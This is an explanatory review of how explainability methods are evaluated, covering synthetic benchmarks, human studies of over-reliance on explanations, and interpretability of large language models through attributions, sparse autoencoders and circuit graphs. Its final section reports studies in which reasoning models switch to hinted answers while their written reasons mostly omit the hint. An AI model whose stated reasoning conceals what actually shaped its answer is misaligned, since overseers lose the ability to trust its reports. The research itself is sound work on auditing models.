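Many benchmarks derive the correct explanations from the process that generated the data, assuming that the trained model follows that process. *OpenXAI* (2022) notes that this isn't guaranteed in general, and designs its synthetic data so that any accurate model will follow the intended pattern. *XAI-Units* (2025) counters that models trained in practice are imperfect, and pairs its data with models whose workings the researchers set by hand. This makes the correct explanations reliable, but nobody would use the models being tested.

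Benchmarks from 2026 still assume that a network uses the whole of the object it recognises. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and treats the whole shape as the correct explanation. The background can't predict the answer, so highlighting it is probably a mistake. But a network might recognise a square from one corner, and a map that accurately highlighted that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

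*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 20 features, 15 of which are pure noise in one task. It takes the correct attributions from the formula that generated the data and scores only the cases that the network classifies correctly. A correct classification doesn't prove that the network used the formula, since a flexible model can also fit some of the noise. The correct attributions are calculated by multiplying slopes by distances from the average, which resembles the gradient-times-input calculation that the paper's own method builds on.

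A perfect model can use a feature that, by itself, has no relationship with the outcome in the data. Researchers call such a feature a suppressor. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus interference, x₂ is the interference alone, and the outcome is the signal. The best model is x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is a suppressor that cancels the interference.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tests explanation methods on one linear and three non-linear image tasks. Popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors. The benchmark counts it as a false positive when a method gives importance to features with no statistical relationship to the outcome. That rule is reasonable for someone studying the data, but a score of zero for x₂ would mislead someone studying the model x₁ − x₂, because the model uses x₂ even if x₂ is unrelated to the outcome.

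Success on a small model is also weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. On the three-feature table, the gradient matched the answer key almost perfectly. On silhouettes of 65,536 pixels, with a much deeper network, its overlap with the key was only 0.38, and it ranked pixels no better than chance. Size may not be the only cause, because the two answer keys define importance differently, but gradients are noisy in deep networks, which is a good reason to expect some decline.

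*Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes consistent evidence that explanations of large networks trained in the standard way are unfaithful. It defines faithfulness by what happens when researchers remove features, so the evidence depends partly on how they remove them.

The hospital-tag study is closer to real use than most of these benchmarks, because it keeps real X-rays and a standard type of network and changes only the tag. The tag is therefore the only known part of the correct explanation, so the study can show that a map missed the tag but not whether the rest of the map is right.

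## How well do people read explanations, and what do they gain from them?

A correct explanation can fail because readers misunderstand it, or because they understand it but it doesn't help them. Researchers usually test these problems separately. Some experiments measure whether people can work out what an explanation implies, while others measure whether it helps them predict the model's behavior, catch its errors or make better decisions.

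### New concepts cost more time than extra lines

Working memory holds about seven items, but each item can contain a lot. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader notices CIA, FBI and NSA, which reduces nine items to three. Psychologists call each of these groups a chunk. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to explanations. In their experiments, a cognitive chunk is a newly defined concept that stands for a combination of inputs. For example, an explanation can define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use that word in its rules, or it can repeat the full combination in every rule that needs it.

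Both studies used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their form, and made them about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants in the 2018 study only checked whether a recommendation fitted the rules. Participants in the 2019 study also worked out the recommendation themselves (simulation) and said whether changing one input would change their verdict on a recommendation (a counterfactual question).

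Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They analysed the answers of 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
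| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of extra lines and terms were statistically significant in only one of the two settings.

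The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, but they slowed readers by 8 to 13 seconds. One likely reason is that each name came up only twice after its definition, and every question concerned a new alien with new rules, so readers had to learn names they then barely used. The experiments don't cover people who use the same concepts repeatedly, such as a loan officer who sees the term "debt ratio" fifty times a day.

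None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. Readers with a deadline might make more mistakes instead. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and got more of them wrong.

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) combines speed and accuracy in one measure, the rate at which a person's answers convey information about the model's predictions. Suppose half of a model's predictions are "yes". Someone who matches every prediction in ten seconds conveys one bit per answer, or 0.1 bits per second. Someone who matches 80% of them in five seconds gives more correct answers per minute, but conveys only 0.28 bits per answer, or 0.06 per second,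 because guessing would match half. In crowdsourced experiments, this measure reliably distinguished between explanation methods.

The longest explanations in the alien experiments had about ten lines, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from those experiments to a list of 1,821 attribution scores.

### People who saw the formula missed more errors

In the alien experiments, the explanation contained everything needed for the answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested people on a more familiar problem, where participants could also judge whether the model was right. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices, nearly all of them with a model's help.

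All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those given a model all saw the same predicted price. The models differed only in whether they used two features or eight and whether participants saw the formula or a black box. The formula was a linear regression with visible coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Because the formula was the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation of it, unfaithfulness can't account for any of the results.

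The first experiment had 1,250 participants and tested three things:

- **Forward simulation.** People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula at all.
- **Following the model.** On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. They would have been more accurate if they had simply copied either one.
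- **Noticing errors.** The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. For the third, the researchers measured how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

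Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights also showed no difference between the simple visible model and the complex black box. But the 1,000 participants had to price every apartment before they saw the model, and this time those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors.

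Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants and didn't ask them for a first estimate, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price. The difference essentially disappeared when a warning pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

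This result fits the overload account but doesn't rule out others. The fourth experiment used only two-feature models, which gave people little information to be overloaded by. A visible formula may also make a high price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1.05 million. A warning would help in that case too. Both accounts support flagging unusual cases and letting people form their own estimate first.

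Karolczak and Stefanowski go beyond this study's findings when they cite it as evidence that transparent feature importance scores make people worse at detecting errors. Its participants saw a model's coefficients, not importance scores, and one of its four experiments found no such harm.

### Data scientists accept charts too easily

Experts may read explanations better than the general public. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show the model itself.

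The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, most of them by tampering with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The age chart then had a spike at 38. Another feature listed federal employees under three names.

Participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Four people noticed the spike and one noticed the duplicate names. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the age of 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

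The chart accurately showed that the model predicted higher incomes for people aged 38, and the participant read it correctly. But the participant took the explanation as a reason to believe the pattern, when it was evidence that something was wrong with the data. Ribeiro and colleagues had instead taken the odd words in their newsgroup classifier as a reason to distrust it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and scrambled the charts for about half of them, swapping the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. Participants with scrambled charts were just as confident as the others that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the charts' content did have some influence. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and about two thirds of all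 participants considered the model ready for use. One person with a scrambled SHAP chart explained that a married college graduate with a full-time job would naturally earn more.

People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP read theirs, and found the work less demanding. The two groups used different models with almost the same accuracy, so the study compared each model together with its charts. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although all had a tutorial.

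### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

A person can also read an explanation correctly and then infer too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used simple models of disease risk, whose explanations were certain to be faithful. For each of four kinds of explanation, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

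For example, the rejected loan applicant's counterfactual shows that an income of 39 would have been enough for approval, but not that income was the most important reason for her rejection. Reducing her debt from 20 to 1 would also have raised her score to 50, so a counterfactual about debt would have been equally correct.

When the explanation contained the information needed to answer a question, people answered correctly 85% of the time with a chart of how two features affect the prediction, 68% with a list of feature importances, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with a diagram of the model. When the explanation left the question open, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% of those answers were correct. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance list or the model diagram were more confident than those who recognised that it didn't settle the question.

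Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are especially likely to mislead. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general. It comes from one pair of questions for each of four kinds of explanation, so some of the questions may have been harder than others. Also, people who did better on the questions about what the explanations showed did no worse on the other questions, though we would expect them to do worse if understanding itself misled people.

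One remedy is to show several explanations, so that each provides information the others leave out. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) tried this in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* with 30 people who worked in or studied data science. For each of 12 patients, participants judged whether a model had correctly predicted if the patient's kidneys would suddenly fail. Six of the model's 12 predictions were wrong.

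For each patient, participants first saw an attribution, then the same attribution with an ICE curve for the most important feature, and finally both of these with Shapley values and another ICE curve. A single patient has only one curve per feature, so overplotting was not a problem. Accuracy rose from 52.2% on the first screen to 65.8% on the third, and "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8% to 5.2%.

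Part of the improvement came from people giving definite answers more often, since "I don't know" counted as wrong. Among definite answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. Participants also had more time to think because they saw the same patient three times, and no comparison group had the extra time without the extra explanations. The researchers chose patients for whom three experts agreed on what the explanations implied, which probably made the explanations look more useful than they would be for a random patient. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 warned that more explanations could overload the reader.

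*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* found that more information improved people's accuracy on average. In a study of 14 doctors, *What is Interpretable?* (2018) found that more evidence didn't always increase their confidence in a decision-support system. Thirty computer scientists tried to predict the doctors' ratings, but their predictions differed from the results. The two studies don't contradict each other, because accuracy and confidence are different outcomes.

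### Can people predict what the model will do?

Forward simulation tests understanding more strictly than a question about a chart, but an explanation can reveal the answer. Suppose a participant must predict the rejected loan applicant's score and sees the average score of 70 and the applicant's SHAP values of −35, −15 and −8. The participant can add these numbers to get 12 without learning anything about how the lender's model works.

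Experimenters can avoid this by explaining some cases and testing people on others without showing an explanation. They can also use counterfactual simulation, in which people see the explanation for one input and predict the output after a stated change. If the applicant's income rose to 39, for example, her SHAP value of −35 for a gap of 20 would suggest a gain of about 33 points and a score of 45. The true score is 50, so a participant who relied on the SHAP value would wrongly predict a rejection. The gradient of 2 points per thousand gives the right answer. Counterfactual simulation can therefore show that an exact attribution leads its readers to a wrong prediction.

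Someone who ignores the explanation and gives the answer she believes is true will still match an accurate model most of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced their test cases between the model's correct and incorrect predictions. They also compared people who had studied examples with explanations to people who had studied the same kind of examples without them.

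"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. Participants predicted a model's output for a given input (forward simulation) and for a changed version of an input (counterfactual simulation). Clear benefits were rare, though LIME helped people predict a model of tabular data, and explanations by typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped.

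In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues reported larger tests on image classifiers, with 1,150 people. Attribution maps helped people predict a classifier that relied on a biased background, but didn't help them predict a classifier's failures on ordinary photographs of many kinds of object. Computed faithfulness scores were a poor guide to how useful a map was to people. This is only limited evidence against the scores, since a map can be faithful and still not contain what a person needs to make a prediction.

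*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) asked nearly 1,000 people to use explanations to judge models' predictions about images. The explanations led people to believe that even incorrect predictions were right, and were too similar for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Do people make better decisions?

Many explanations are meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide whether people do this. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person who accepts all its advice gets 80 right. If an explanation leads her to correct ten of the model's errors but also to overrule ten of its correct answers, she still gets 80. Researchers therefore have to count how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject correct advice. Schmidt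 and Biessmann derive a measure of excessive trust, which identifies when people's decisions are too strongly biased towards the model's predictions.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues tested real fraud analysts, giving them first only the data, then also the model's score, and then also an explanation. The analysts were most accurate, though slowest, with only the data. Adding the score lowered their accuracy, and adding the explanation recovered part of the loss. Baniecki and colleagues cite the result as evidence that explanations improve accuracy, but this is true only in comparison with showing the score without an explanation.

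Statistical reviews of many experiments have found similar results. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with explained advice than without any advice, but no better than with the model's prediction alone, which suggests that the benefit came from the prediction. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, some with explanations and some without. On average, people working with a system did worse than either the person or the system, whichever was better, would have done alone, as also happened with the ordinary apartments in New York.

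More recent work has tried to improve the interface. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant that people could question about the system. The assistant improved understanding and increased trust, but people relied too much on the system's advice with either interface. A version of the assistant powered by a large language model made over-reliance worse.

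The evidence would be stronger if more researchers tested their explanations on people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate. They also left out human–computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

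### Why satisfaction and trust are weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring whether it did. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six said the methods had been moderately or significantly helpful, but 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Some of them may well have benefited, but they couldn't tell whether a convincing explanation was also faithful.

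A high rating shows that an explanation is plausible. It would be evidence of faithfulness only if people rated faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts, in which the features had the wrong names, test this directly. Participants found them about as reasonable as the correct charts.

Ratings can also reflect factors unrelated to the explanation's content. Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Lage and colleagues found that people preferred explanations they could process quickly, but noted that participants earned more per hour by finishing sooner.

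Ratings also don't reliably predict what people will do. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

Trust can even be harmful. Lage and colleagues describe an earlier study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Measuring only trust would therefore have favored the detailed explanations.

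### What a failed study leaves open

When an explanation doesn't help people, the experiment rarely shows why. The explanation may have been unfaithful, its display may have been confusing, or the task may have needed information that no explanation of the model could provide.

The apartment experiments are unusually informative because the formula was certain to be correct. One line of warning text removed the harm caused by showing the formula, so the harm depended on how people saw the formula and the apartment. If the researchers had shown SHAP values instead and stopped after the first experiment, many readers would have blamed SHAP for the harm.

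Kaur and colleagues point out that some of the charts in their study used different scales on their axes. Many participants didn't notice and so misjudged how much each feature contributed, which could have happened even if the SHAP values were exact.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. Suppose loan officers see the rejected applicant's SHAP values and have to decide whether the lender was wrong to turn her down. The values describe how the formula reached 12, not whether she would repay the loan, so even perfectly accurate and clearly displayed values might not improve the decision. Explanations can help with such a task when the reader knows something that isn't in the model. For example, most people know that a third bathroom adds little to the price of a one-bedroom apartment, and they could see from the apartment-price formula that the model doesn't account for this.

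To separate these causes, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed. They could show faithful and scrambled explanations in the same display, and then show the faithful one in a second display. If people do equally badly with the faithful and scrambled explanations, they aren't using the faithful one's content. If they do better with the second display, the first display caused at least part of the problem. The task must also be one where an ideal explanation would help, which researchers can check by giving some participants a short, correct statement of what the model does. Few studies have enough participants for all these comparisons.

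### Explanations that are cheaper to check than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves and the consequences of being wrong. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, a person who wants to save effort will ignore the explanation and accept the answer.

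In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system, which was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that were harder to check had a smaller effect. People also followed wrong advice less often when they could earn more money for a correct answer.

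This account helps explain several of the earlier failures. Checking an eight-feature formula takes more work than glancing at the apartment, and checking thousands of attribution scores takes far more. But mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because a person can trace a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall. A person can't check in the same way, from the numbers −35, −15 and −8, whether the applicant would have repaid her loan.

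## Can explanations of large language models be read and checked?

A large language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Researchers explain the output by scoring the tokens in the prompt, by describing the network's internal activity, or by asking the model for its reasons. The scores and descriptions of internal activity soon become too much to read. The model's stated reasons are easy to read, but it may give a convincing reason that had no effect on its answer.

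### Scoring the prompt

An attribution explains one number, which for a language model is usually the log-probability of one token in the answer. An answer of 200 tokens has 200 such numbers. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each number needs 1,000 scores, for a total of 200,000. Each answer token also depends on the answer tokens before it, which adds 19,900 scores. Reading all the scores at ten seconds each would take more than 25 days without a break.

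The number of queries grows more slowly than the number of scores to read. If a program hides one prompt token and keeps the original answer fixed, a single query returns the new probability of every answer token, so a thousand queries fill the whole table of 200,000 scores.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) shows such a table, of input tokens against output tokens, as a heat map. ELIA is a web application that presents several analyses of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. When 18 computer science students tried ELIA, the heat map got the lowest median rating for ease of use in the study, 3 out of 5. The table has none of the recognisable shapes that make heat maps of photographs easy to read.

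Grouping words into sentences also helps here, because a prompt with 50 sentences needs only 50 scores for each statement the user asks about. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, hides random sets of sentences, records how probable the original statement remains, and fits a linear model that gives most sentences a score of zero. The user can read the few sentences with nonzero scores and check whether they support the statement, but only further queries can show whether the language model relied on them.

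Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing single words, but a score for "the applicant has not missed a payment" doesn't show whether the word "not" made any difference. Repeated information is another problem, because if two documents give the same income, hiding only one may not change the output. ContextCite hides random sets of sources that sometimes include both documents, so both get some credit, but its linear model can't represent that either one would have been enough.

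### Millions of internal features, each with a label

Mechanistic interpretability, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it, studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The obvious units to study are single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active internal features chosen from a very large set. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as:

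z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small) that represents one token at one layer. Each entry of z is the activation of one internal feature, and the function σ sets most of these activations to zero. Each internal feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active internal features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all of z at zero. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 64 of 16,384 internal features are active at each token.

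Larger models get larger sets of features. OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million internal features on GPT-4. Reading one label for each feature, at ten seconds a label, would take about five years without a break.

People can't write that many labels either, so another language model does it. It receives passages in which an internal feature is strongly active and writes a label describing what they have in common. A scoring model then predicts from the label where the feature will be active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it wasn't, so guessing would get about half right. The average score was 0.72. A label about percent signs scored 0.95, but a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

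### An accurate label for something that has no effect

A label score measures how well the label predicts when an internal feature is active, but not how the internal feature affects the output. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads application letters, and one internal feature is active exactly when a letter mentions a recent move. The label "recent change of address" would score close to 1, but the internal feature would have no effect on any decision if the later layers did not use it.

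Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also received plausible labels. This can happen because even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text, so an internal feature can follow a word without the network having learned anything. In much the same way, edge-like image maps remained after a network was scrambled.

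A sparse autoencoder with better label scores can do worse on other tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing training data: a random sample of the model's internal activity, and a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample gave higher label scores in 79% of matched comparisons. The random sample gave better reconstructions and did better on several tests of whether editing internal features changes the intended part of the model's behaviour. Choosing by label score would therefore often have meant picking the sparse autoencoder that was worse for changing the model's behaviour.

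Two kinds of experiment measure what an internal feature does:

- **Ablation** sets its activation to zero, rebuilds the layer's activity from the remaining internal features, and lets the model continue.
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount to its activation instead.

Ablation and steering both need a comparison run in which the researcher reconstructs the model's activity without otherwise changing it, because the reconstruction is imperfect and alters the output by itself. Neither result is conclusive. Ablation may have no effect because another internal feature carries the same information, and strong steering can produce activity that never occurs in normal use.

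### SHAP scores for internal features

Attribution methods use less computation to estimate which internal features matter. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such estimates with interventions on GPT-2 Small. They trained a classifier to predict from the internal features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain that classifier. They then steered 116 internal features one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

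The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. Importance ignores the sign of the effect, and direction includes it.

| Scores compared with steering | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network as classifier | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP's two importance correlations are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but weak. Its direction correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

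SHAP values can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, so estimation error can't explain the first row. One possible cause is that the classifier can use any information in GPT-2's internal activity, including information that GPT-2 never uses to choose the next word.

The other cause is averaging. For a linear classifier, an internal feature's average SHAP value is:

weight × (mean activation in the reviews tested − mean activation in the background reviews)

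Both groups of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their means is mostly sampling error. For example, an internal feature with a weight of +2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52 gets an average of −0.04, although it raises the classifier's output. Another background sample could reverse the sign. We should therefore expect a direction correlation near zero even if GPT-2 used its internal features exactly as the classifier does. The weights don't have this problem, and they reached 0.410.

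Xie and Al-Moubayed also scored single reviews without averaging. Among active internal features, this raised the direction correlation with ablation from −0.311 to 0.144. The correlation is still low, so averaging isn't the whole explanation.

When the classifier was a neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far higher than with the interventions. This supports the earlier point that methods can agree because they share assumptions. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, so the exact correlations may differ in other models.

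### Another training run, another set

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of two runs one to one and called a pair shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). In sets of about 32,000 features trained on a small model, 42% were shared. In sets of about 131,000 trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

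Some of these had good labels. For example, one had no real counterpart in the other run, but its label, about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides up the model's internal activity in a useful way but does not give a full list of what the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues found less instability in 96 runs on GPT-2, where an internal feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This may be because their sets of features were smaller, since Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller sets overlap more, but the two studies also used different models and matching rules. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often.

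An internal feature can also fail to reappear in another run even though no information is lost. Suppose one run finds four perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and another finds (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the unstable internal features in their trained sets differed from run to run but together covered much the same region.

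A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same internal features either. Ghosh and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2% of the internal features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

If an auditor searches a lender's language model for an internal feature about race and doesn't find one, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use race. A search with another random seed might have found one, or the information might be spread over several directions. Finding such a feature and confirming its effect by intervention would be much stronger evidence that the model does use race.

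Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested whether a model's internal features isolate the concepts researchers care about. In a multiple-choice question, the concept might be the position of the correct answer. The researchers took the part of the internal activity that was supposed to hold this concept, copied it in from a run on a different question, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. The best method searched for a direction that matched a concept specified in advance, which helps people who already know what they are looking for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this test from methods that use non-linear functions.

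### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph shows which internal features are active on one prompt, as nodes, and how strongly each affects the next, as edges. To draw one, researchers replace parts of the network with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what those parts compute. The imitation isn't exact, so the graph also needs error nodes for whatever the internal features miss.

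Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. If every graph takes three hours to read, whether or not it proves useful, getting one useful graph takes about 12 hours of work. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so they aren't a typical sample.

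Readers also need to know whether a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues use circuits made of larger parts of the network, but their test applies more widely. They replace everything outside the circuit with the activity from a run on a different input, and calculate:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours one of two competing answers, and "empty" means the model with every part replaced. Suppose m is 0 for the empty circuit and 4 for the full model. A circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Another circuit, which leaves out the parts that work against the answer, might reach 6 and have a faithfulness of 1.5.

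The benchmark averages over circuits of many sizes in two ways. The first average rewards high values, so it would rank the circuit at 1.5 above the one at 0.75. The second measures the distance from 1 and would reverse that ranking. An auditor needs the second, because a circuit doesn't describe the model accurately if it favours the answer more strongly than the model does.

Each replaced part takes a value it has on some input, but the combination of values may never occur, like a child with a driving licence.

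### Do the written reasons mention what changed the answer?

A model's written reasons are short, and the model can produce them for any answer. Most tests of them change the input in a way that affects the answer, then check whether the reasons mention the change. In the usual version, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the score over the questions where the model switches to the hinted option:

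hint verbalization = switches whose explanation names the hint as a reason / all switches

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions and 14 of its explanations mention the hint, the score is 70%. The hint is a planted fault, like the hospital tag on the X-rays, so the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer. But a model that sometimes changes its answer at random will pick the hinted option by chance in a few cases, and an explanation that leaves out the hint is correct in those cases.

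In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They report that when a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gives more recent figures for models including Qwen3.5-27B and Step-3.5-Flash. The overall rate was 69.7%, but it depended heavily on the type of hint and on whether a Claude Sonnet model or a program based on text patterns marked the explanations.

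| Type of hint | Cases | Marked by Claude Sonnet | Marked by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sycophancy hints, which appeal to a person's opinion, have the highest rate by one marker and the second lowest by the other, possibly because an explanation can repeat a hint's words without stating that the hint affected the answer. The overall rate also depends on the mix of hints. Grader and unethical hints make up 59% of the cases, and an unweighted average of the five types' rates would be 63%. Because the rate depends so much on the marker and the hints, the rise from Chen and colleagues' 25% and 39% doesn't show that the models have improved.

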